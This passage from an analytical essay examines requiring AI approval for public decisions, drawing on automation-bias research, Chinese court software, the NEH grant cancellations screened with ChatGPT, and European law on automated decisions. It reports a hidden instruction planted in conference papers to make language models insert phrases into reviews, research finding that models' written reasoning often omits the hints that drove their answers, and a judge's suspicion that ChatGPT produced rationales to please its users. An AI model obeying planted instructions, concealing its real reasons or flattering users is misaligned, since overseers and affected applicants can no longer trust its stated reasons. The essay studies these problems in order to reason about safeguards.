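Here the gain is what a correct override is worth to the head, the effort is the time the explanation takes, and the blame is how much the head suffers personally if an override turns out badly. Suppose the gain is worth four hours of work. If explaining took no time and the blame were also equivalent to four hours, the head would override whenever q was above 50%. A two-hour explanation raises the threshold to 75%. If the blame then rises to the equivalent of ten hours, the head needs to be 86% sure.

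Deferring can also be sensible. By Eastmere's figures, the model judges 86% of proposals correctly and the officials 76%. If their errors are independent, the official is right in only about a third of their disagreements, so an official with no other information should usually go along with the model. An official who knows something the page leaves out, such as what the rowing coach is like, may have good reason not to, but won't notice the omission if they sign without reading.

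Experience encourages officials to defer to the verdict. About seven in eight certified grants are good, so an official who reads them all carefully will mostly find nothing wrong. Some of the bad ones will take years to fail, and by then perhaps nobody will connect the failure with the signature.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, people follow bad advice, as when an official drops a good grant because of a mistaken objection. In an error of omission, they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a padded budget on a certified page.

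The experiment closest to Eastmere's rule is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a task in which they reviewed labels an AI system had suggested for data. When participants had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked automation. The task involved no superior and no blame, and correcting a label takes less work than writing a reasoned reply to a list of objections, so an official would probably face more pressure to accept the AI's verdict. But an official is also likely to care more about a grant than a paid participant does about a label, which could make deferring less appealing.

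*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not measure how often real AI systems make wrong suggestions.

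People were much better at overruling the system when it was wrong in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample (143 cases) and 3.9% in the other (20 cases). The study looked only at errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people miss something when the system doesn't flag it.

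The participants may have differed from the radiologists partly because they had committed to an answer before the advice arrived. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. The participants also lost nothing by keeping their answer. But the tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to any one feature.

Other influences are less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, finds that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes it worse. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that an AI's explanations can increase reliance on bad advice, but reduce it when checking the advice is easier than doing the task alone. An Eastmere official can easily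 check for a missing recipient, but not a claim that only the police records can settle.

The problem also arises with advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes another experiment, in which doctors received advice written by people, some of it labeled as coming from an AI. Bad advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

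Nobody in these experiments had to explain a disagreement to a superior. Some Chinese judges do, which makes their courts the closest working example of software that checks officials' reasoning. The software is only a partial gatekeeper, because it compares a draft ruling with earlier ones without testing whether the argument is sound, and the judge explains any departure to a person.

The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) describes a rule that took effect on 31 July 2020 and officially aims at consistency. It requires judges to search for similar past cases in certain circumstances, including when the legal principle is unclear, when the case is going to the court's senior decision-making committee, and when a court president or division head asks for a search. The judge is responsible for the accuracy of the results. If the search turns up one of the "guiding cases" chosen by the Supreme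 People's Court, the judge should refer to it unless it conflicts with newer law. On paper, the judge is free to depart from other past rulings.

Software makes it harder for judges to use that freedom. Yang (2021), in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, listed the automatic delivery of similar cases and "early warning of judgment deviation" among the courts' reforms. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork and court documents that the system alerts the judge when a draft ruling differs from earlier ones or from internal guidelines, and that some platforms propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must justify it to the court's leadership before going further.

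Suppose a judge drafts a four-month sentence for a thief who has repaid the victim, and the similar cases the system finds all brought eight months or more. The judge can match those cases by typing an eight instead of a four. To keep the four-month sentence, the judge has to convince a superior who also influences promotions.

Luo argues that the arrangement creates a presumption against independent reasoning. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu province called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views. Luo also finds that judges begin with the recommended outcome and then look for precedents that justify it. The written reasons would then reveal little about why the judges chose that outcome. Internal court authorities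 often define what counts as a similar case, so they can influence the comparison before any judge sees it.

Luo's account gives no figures for how often alerts appear or how often judges keep their drafts despite an alert, so it is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how many rulings it changes.

### Different courts and their political setting

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines two court systems that the authorities hold up as models, though systems differ widely across China. In one of them, in the Sichuan city of Yibin, the platform records every step a judge takes and can freeze a case over a procedural problem such as a missed deadline. The judge must then report to a court leader, who can unfreeze the case. The platform also sends sensitive cases to court leaders and records whether they respond, which gives them, as well as judges,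 a reason not to ignore the software.

The other platform, in Jiangxi province, lets judges object when a higher court overturns their rulings. The court admits in its report that lower judges were reluctant to object, and that higher judges disliked it when they did. Giving people an official way to object evidently doesn't make them comfortable using it. Both accounts are based mainly on what courts wrote about their own systems, and Papagianneas doesn't study how judges behave in practice.

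Politics explains much of this design. Chinese courts work under Communist Party leadership, and court leaders answer for the political consequences of rulings as well as their legal quality. Reforms from 2014 onwards took away the leaders' power to sign off on judgments in cases they hadn't heard, and made judges responsible for their cases for life. Leaders then worried about losing control of sensitive cases, and the platforms let them supervise again through recorded steps. Some of the apparent deference to software in these courts is therefore deference to the superiors who use it. A city outside China could expect less of this deference, though Eastmere's head of parks also has a boss and might be just as unwilling to send that boss a memo disputing the model.

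In Shenzhen's courts, by contrast, the judge reaches a preliminary decision before a language model drafts the reasons for it, and the judge then revises the draft, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The system has helped with more than 600,000 cases since June 2024. Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar who interviewed about twenty of the city's judges and developers, told Yicai that many judges resisted the system at first, but most of them accepted it once they found it saved time.

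Deciding first should protect the judges from being swayed by a machine's answer, but Liu worries about an "echo" of the judge's own bias. A model that always supplies orderly arguments for the first decision may entrench a mistake that the judge would have noticed while struggling to write the reasons. Liu stresses that the evidence doesn't yet confirm this.

Heavier caseloads could make judges rely more on the model's draft. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's figure of 744 cases per judge in 2025, up 249 from the year before. In a 2,000-hour working year, that leaves about 2.7 hours per case, down from four. Spending an hour rewriting the model's reasons would take up more than a third of that time.

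### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports the best figures on the use of such software, which come from Shanghai's prosecution service. Prosecutors there use a system called "206", which compares a case with past verdicts on more than 50 variables, such as whether the suspect has a job and whether the victim has forgiven them, and recommends a sentence. Cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, and 65.6% of those made without it.

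Wu and Lin consider these real improvements, and the system may well have made sentences more consistent. But a judge's agreement would show that a recommendation was right only if the judge had reached the same sentence independently, and the 206 system assists judges as well as prosecutors. If both look at the same number, they will tend to agree whether or not it is fair. The whole rise in acceptance could have come from judges going along with just three in ten of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in routine cases, where judges accept most recommendations anyway.

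The time saved is also ambiguous, because a prosecutor can save time by searching faster or by thinking less. Wu and Lin's fieldwork, reported in their journal article *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), suggests that prosecutors sometimes think less. Those who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts called for a different one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The article also identifies problems with the accuracy of the system's output.

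Defendants may defer as well. In China, 87% of criminal cases now go through a procedure in which suspects who admit guilt can get a lighter sentence. Prosecutors may show suspects the system's prediction during these negotiations. A suspect who is told that the system predicts three to five years has little basis for disputing it. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it.

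### The official position

China's Supreme People's Court has said repeatedly that judges must decide cases. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbids AI to decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and anyone may decline to use it or stop using it. The stated aims are to lighten judges' workload, make rulings more uniform and prevent corruption.

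The same document tells courts to develop software that warns when rulings deviate from the usual standards, and lists this under judicial management. A judge's right to refuse the software's help means less if the court's managers still receive its warnings.

In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026). In the same speech, he promoted a single national platform on which courts can supervise each case from start to finish (Zhu, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026). The court was still consulting on detailed rules in November.

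Making the judge solely responsible could make them either more or less willing to override the system. Papagianneas cites research in which lifelong responsibility made judges more willing to resist interference from their leaders, and it might make them resist bad software too. But if a judge overrides an alert and turns out to be wrong, the alert is on record as evidence against them. Wu and Lin found that the 206 system's complexity gave people a ready excuse for errors in sentencing. If that excuse is accepted even informally, following the system is safer for the judge.

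### Reviewers who broke a promise to work unaided

An institution might try to preserve independent judgement by having people promise not to use AI. The watermarking at the 2026 ICML conference came close to testing this, as its organisers describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). One policy banned language models from reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their text. Everyone the organisers placed under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it.

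The watermark was a hidden instruction telling any language model that read the paper to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used a model despite the ban, in a total of 795 reviews, and 51 of them had done so in more than half of their reviews. The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 of the offenders, whose reviewing duties were tied to their own papers.

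The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but the true rate among reviewers under the ban was certainly higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models. The method also caught only reviewers who gave a model the whole file and pasted in its output, and word of it spread early in the review period. False accusations are unlikely to have inflated the number, since Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one wrong flag at 1 in 10,000.

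This is an analogy, since the reviewers didn't need a model's approval to make a decision. Some of them may also have formed their own opinion of the paper and had a model write it up. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's motives. Still, the reviewers knew the technology well and had agreed to work without it. Eastmere couldn't assume that its officials were judging grants for themselves just because a rule required it.

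### Loss of skill

People who stop examining cases get worse at examining them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. Because the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, differences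 in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing an argument, so the size of the effect may not be the same for officials.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Shenzhen's system suggests questions for judges to ask at hearings, which the court considers especially useful for inexperienced judges. The suggestions will help them through their first hearings, but judges learn to find the weak point in a case partly by working out what to ask. The Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) reports that participants in the court's November 2026 consultation said the system demands more of judges' abilities and raises new questions about training young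 staff.

### When the gatekeeper fails

Eastmere may count on its officials to take over if the model breaks down or the supplier withdraws it. Suppose three years of signing certificates have made them worse judges, so that they now pass 75% of good grants instead of 80%, and 40% of bad ones instead of 30%. Working alone again, they would pass 450 good grants and 160 bad ones, compared with 480 and 120 before the city bought the gatekeeper.

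Officials may also lack the time. If the city handles 20 large grants a week and each needs two hours of careful reading, the work fills a 40-hour week. Signing certificates at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours, so the city will reasonably give its officials other duties. After a week's outage, they will have 40 hours of reading to do and only about three hours set aside for it. The council could order a full manual review and still get very little reviewing, because many officials will be tempted to sign without reading. As the ICML case suggests, some might also quietly paste the pages into a chatbot.

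Shenzhen's figures suggest how dependent an institution can become. If the system accounts for the whole increase in the number of cases each judge handles, judges who lost it would go back to about 495 cases a year, leaving a third of their present caseload unheard. Going back may also be impractical. Papagianneas observes that once a court has stopped using paper, it is almost impossible to handle a case outside the platform.

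## Responsibility and the right to contest a refusal

When Eastmere's officials sign whatever the gatekeeper certifies, somebody still has to answer for the wrong verdicts. Public law has long settled who that is by requiring the people who decide to state their reasons. A gatekeeper also relies on stated reasons, but it changes who must give them and to whom. The parks officer must explain the rowing club grant to a model, and if the grant is refused, nobody has to tell the club why.

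### Why public bodies give reasons

American federal agencies must usually show a rational link between the facts they find and the choice they make, a test the Supreme Court applied in 1983 to a dispute over car safety. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. English judges recognise no general duty to give reasons, but they require them where fairness calls for them.

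One purpose of the duty to give reasons is to make officials test their reasoning, since an official who has to write an argument down may notice that it doesn't work. With a gatekeeper, the officer who writes the page still gets some of this benefit, unless a model drafts the page. The official who used to weigh the grant loses the benefit, because the certificate replaces the argument that official would have had to make.

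Reasons also let people challenge a decision. A refused applicant who learns that the city counted a cost twice can point this out to someone who can reverse the refusal. Eastmere's gatekeeper sends its objections to the officer, who can only rewrite the page and submit it to the same model, and the club may never learn that anyone proposed a grant.

Finally, a signed statement of reasons records who made a decision and why, so that voters, auditors and judges know whom to question. Requiring an AI system's approval undermines this purpose most, because nobody can dismiss a model or question it under oath. A person has to answer for the refusal instead, and that person may not know why the model refused.

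The reasons also have to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. That principle later helped to reveal a set of ChatGPT verdicts.

### The humanities grants case

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued in *ACLS v. McDonald*, named after the American Council of Learned Societies and the endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald. The case is only an analogy for an AI gatekeeper, because the government screened existing grants once, to find ones to cancel, and did not set up ongoing screening of new proposals. But the court record shows in unusual detail how officials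 used a language model's one-line reasons to decide who kept public money.

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the ruling by the federal judge in the case (McMahon, 2026), describes how two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, screened the grants. Neither had worked in government, grant administration or the humanities. Fox pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT with a fixed question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and then explain, all in under 120 characters. ACLS (2026), which has published the court exhibits, counts 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted this way. Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

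Almost anything could count, because the question included the words "at all" and there was no definition. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts, whose preservation would share "valuable cultural heritage". It also flagged a museum's grant for heating and cooling equipment.

The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with earlier ratings by NEH staff. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and 1,057 of them, or 72%, carried the DEI label. Fox also labelled every grant that the staff had rated as a risk, so 72% isn't the rate at which ChatGPT said yes. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so roughly nine in ten of the unlabelled grants were cancelled too. ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that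 97% of all active grants were cancelled within three days.

McDonald, who by law headed the agency, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. McDonald asked DOGE to spare those grants, adding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters and signed them with McDonald's typed name. The standard letter cited the President's agenda and the agency's priorities, but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Someone with a grant for a book on Roman law would therefore not have known to argue that the book had nothing to do with DEI.

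### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials had penalised some grants for views they associated with DEI and others for their association with the previous administration. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because officials had cancelled grants on the basis of race, religion, sex and similar traits. Finally, DOGE had no legal power over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chair. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" and held that it did not turn DOGE's decision into the agency's.

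The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a ChatGPT rationale and kept the grant. McMahon held that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government’s own for constitutional purposes". A Canadian tribunal had reasoned similarly in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a customer about fares.

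The ruling doesn't forbid agencies from using AI. A careful human reader applying the same test for DOGE would have broken the same constitutional rules. McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under administrative law. To decide that claim, a court would ask whether a 120-character rationale is an adequate reason.

The case also leaves open how a court would treat a standing requirement for AI approval. These plaintiffs could sue because they had held grants and lost money. McMahon had earlier dismissed their claims about the agency's future funding of projects, and accepted in the 2026 opinion that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. Someone whose new application was rejected because of ChatGPT's answer to the same question would have a harder case, and might never learn that the question was asked.

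Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. However, a federal appeals court is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The centre, a legal advocacy group, notes that DOGE's separate keyword search covered terms such as "Black" and "gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual".

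### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

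An institution could try to get around the word "solely" by having a person sign each verdict. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would claim to have decided nothing, the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

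In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Showing her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

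If Eastmere were in the EU, a refusal under its hard veto would clearly count as an automated decision, because the gatekeeper stops the grant without any official's involvement. A certificate is less clear, because an official must still approve the payment. If officials sign nearly every certified page without reading it, as the evidence on deference suggests they might, SCHUFA implies that the certificate is the real decision. The same reasoning could cover a comply-or-explain rule if officials hardly ever depart from the verdict.

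The safeguards also fit poorly with a hard veto. A refused applicant's right to insist that a person reconsider is worth little unless that person can reverse the refusal, in which case the veto is no longer hard.

But these rights belong to individuals and concern their personal data. A violinist who applied to Eastmere for a personal stipend could use them, but the rowing club couldn't, because the GDPR protects living people, not organisations. The officer who wrote the page couldn't easily claim that refusing someone else's grant was a decision about the officer. Article 22 doesn't cover most of what a justification gatekeeper would refuse in a city hall.

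### State laws on medical refusals

Several American states have narrower rules for health insurance. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse or reduce care on the ground that the patient doesn't need it. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids firms that review treatment from letting an automated system make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement. Medicare's WISeR pilot has a similar rule. State insurance laws generally don't bind Medicare or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

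These laws restrict software from refusing requests but not from approving them. That makes sense when a mistaken refusal harms a patient and a mistaken approval costs an insurer money. It applies less well to Eastmere, where taxpayers pay for mistaken approvals and a club that is refused can still keep its boats.

A required human signature may also involve very little review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims whose diagnosis didn't match a list of accepted tests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment and applied only after treatment. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is aimed at this practice, but an inspector would need records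 of how long each review took to know whether a doctor had complied.

### Who answers for each kind of mistake

A false pass leaves evidence. If the rowing club exists only on paper, $80,000 has gone to a named recipient, and the file contains a page written by an officer, a certificate and an official's approval. An auditor can ask whether the officer lied, whether the official read the page and whether the council made a sensible choice of AI system. Each of them can shift the blame. The officer can say that they met the criteria, the official that they relied on the certificate, and the council that it followed the supplier's advice. The supplier's contract will probably limit its liability to the fees the city paid.

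In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Eastmere official, who had ten minutes and a certificate to work with, would likely be blamed in this way.

A false block usually leaves no visible loss. On Eastmere's earlier figures, with independent errors, the gate passes 24 bad grants and stops 48 good ones that officials wanted. When it stops a good grant, no money goes missing and no promise to a recipient is broken. The department that proposed the grant can't sue its own city, and the club had no right to the money. Officials can truthfully say that they approved the club and the model refused it. So unless the council makes someone responsible in advance, nobody has to answer for the more common mistake.

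Suing the supplier would rarely help. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. A grant that was never paid is a purely financial loss, which the directive excludes.

People may not even be able to rely on a favourable verdict. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had paid a large debt after a letter from the tax office appeared to waive the interest. An officer had entered details into a template and sent the letter without checking what it promised. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter recorded no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The dissenting judge thought the law would have to change, because machines would be making more and more decisions without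 such a process. On the majority's reasoning, a club that hired a coach because Eastmere's system had approved its grant might find that the city had made no decision to award the money.

### Whether elected officials can bind themselves

Eastmere's council has promised not to spend above $50,000 without a model's approval. Elected bodies also limit their own power in other ways, such as leaving interest rates to central banks and requiring larger majorities for some votes, often because they expect to be tempted later. A council that knows it favours friendly clubs before elections could have good reason to want a model whose refusal it can't overrule when it makes the decision.

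The usual legal objection is that someone given a decision by law must keep making it themselves. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), an English company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each, and applied for investment grants. The Board refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy because a body with thousands of applications needs rules, but only if officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A gatekeeper does read every page, whereas the £25 rule depended only on price. But under a hard veto no official can make an exception for an unforeseen case, so in English law the council would probably need clear authority from Parliament to use one.

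American judges have worried more about who receives the power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which the producers proposed prices and a public commission approved or changed them. The company that trains Eastmere's model has far less at stake in a rowing club than the producers had in wages, and the council writes the criteria. But the Court accepted the second scheme because a public body made the final decision, and a hard veto takes the final decision on each grant away from the council.

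McMahon's finding about the fig leaf supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because DOGE overrode McDonald's stated objections. An official who freely chooses to trust a certificate hasn't lost control in that way, and McMahon didn't say when habitual trust amounts to giving up control.

The council can reply that it still controls the arrangement, because it can repeal the rule with an ordinary vote, and voters can replace the council. This reply is strong if repeal is easy. It would fail if repeal needed a certificate, or if the city could no longer process grants without the system. And since no council will repeal a rule over one club's summer on the river, the power to repeal helps the next club more than the present one.

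Central banks also differ from a gatekeeper in that their governors publish their reasoning, face questions from legislators and serve fixed terms. Council members could question the gatekeeper's supplier, but the supplier might not know why the model refused the club. Whether that matters depends partly on how far the model's own explanation of the refusal can be trusted.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

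A gatekeeper that refuses the rowing club will give fluent objections, perhaps that the budget lacks detail, but these may have played no part in the refusal. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested for this problem by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the study checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and a newer one may disclose more, but a city would have to test its own.

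Fox's question required ChatGPT to write "Yes" or "No" before its explanation. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation couldn't have led to the answer unless the model had done hidden reasoning first. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and produced rationales to match. Nobody tested this, for example by asking ChatGPT whether the same grants were free of any link to DEI.

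That suspicion is hard to reconcile with another part of the ruling. On equal protection, McMahon treated hundreds of rationales as proof that ChatGPT had picked out grants solely because of race, sex or a similar trait. If ChatGPT invented its rationales to please, they don't show why it answered yes. The conclusion still holds because the government's reasons were what mattered, and Fox had copied the rationales into the lists and testified that he agreed with several of them. When asked why a film about a massacre of Black Americans was DEI, Fox answered that it focused on a single race.

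There may be no one like Fox to ask about a gatekeeper's refusal. If the officer adds a detailed budget and the model refuses again with a new objection, the first objection probably wasn't the whole reason. An official who wants the refusal to stand can still quote the model's respectable-sounding explanation. But an explanation that only sounds right would not meet the Court of Justice's standard in the Austrian case, which requires the principles actually applied.

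People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Judges and grant officers presumably have similar blind spots, and the duty to give reasons has never guaranteed that the reasons are complete.

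### Whether machine verdicts are easier to audit

Defenders of a gatekeeper can also argue that its verdicts are easier to check than a person's. The humanities case supports them. Fox's spreadsheet preserved the question, the description and the answer for every grant submitted, so the plaintiffs could compare the answers for similar grants. ChatGPT answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read about war. If Fox had skimmed the list and struck out grants, the plaintiffs would have had to infer the pattern from the results.

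The people involved left a worse record. Some of their messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, had disappeared. The associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for this, but McMahon refused, partly because the surviving emails, spreadsheets and testimony had already proved the associations' case.

Rerunning a page with one detail changed can help to explain a refusal, as well as expose favouritism. If the rowing club's page passes once the police records are attached, their absence probably contributed to the refusal. This is close to the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, and it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. However, no number of reruns can establish whether a detail that changes the verdict should do so.

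The advantage also depends on someone being able to demand the log. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record, and the ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. The grant holders obtained the records and the ruling because they had a right to sue. A club that Eastmere's gatekeeper turned down would have no such right, and the officer who wrote its page would be asking their employer for evidence against its own system.

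## Ways of limiting the risks and what each costs

Access to the log helps the parks officer only after a refusal. Eastmere could also restrict what its gatekeeper may refuse, make refusals easier to overturn, or have outsiders check the gatekeeper's decisions. These safeguards take staff time, and several reduce one kind of error but allow more of another.

### Restricting the gate to what software can prove

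Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write out proofs in full. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the premises or from earlier steps under fixed rules, so it almost never accepts an invalid one. The kernel gives the same result every time, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. A language model reading prose can only estimate whether an argument holds.

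The software around the kernel can still fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success on a result the kernel had not properly checked. At least three claimed proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

The larger limitation is that the kernel checks only the derivation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of problems that researchers use to test AI provers, with about 10,000 problems in 13 overlapping versions. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and could prove a defect in 398 cases. Some of the formal statements were false. Others had contradictory premises, from which anything can be proved, so a valid proof of such a statement doesn't show that its conclusion is true.

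A correct proof can also be of the wrong statement. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle used Lean to prove a solution to a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for about thirty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that the proof was correct. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

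Somebody therefore has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended, and language models do this imperfectly. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that an AI missed three misstated goals over several rounds of checking its own work, until a person found counterexamples. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model that compared formal statements with the originals was right 84.5% of the time. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean before checking them. The system rarely passed a faulty proof but wrongly faulted 15 of the 56 that were fully correct. A gatekeeper that had to turn an officer's prose into logic would reintroduce many of the errors the logic was meant to remove.

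Some facts about the rowing club grant need little translation before ordinary software can check them. It can add up the budget, look for the club in the register of charities and confirm that the bylaw the officer cites exists. It can also check whether the officer has authority to propose $80,000 and whether the parks budget has that much left. When legal authority depends on what a word means, such as whether a rowing club counts as "youth provision", the city would need a lawyer. No software can prove that summer evenings on the river matter more than street lighting, because that depends on what the council wants.

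Researchers who write rules for AI agents face the same division. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) contrasts the dominant practice of putting a policy into a model's instructions as text with translating it into a program. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write such programs once, in advance, so that every later check is repeatable. It notes that reliable checking gets harder when a policy contains informal guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction".

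A mechanical gate that checked items such as registration and budget would be harder to game and would leave priorities to people. It would also let more bad grants through, since a fake club can have a real registration and a tidy budget. Suppose it stopped 30 of the 120 bad grants that Eastmere's officials approve and, through clerical mismatches, 6 of the 480 good ones. If the model's errors are independent of the officials', its veto stops 96 of the bad grants and 48 of the good ones. Having a model judge the argument would then stop 66 more bad grants than the gate but also 42 more good ones, which is worthwhile if approving a bad grant does at least 0.64 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

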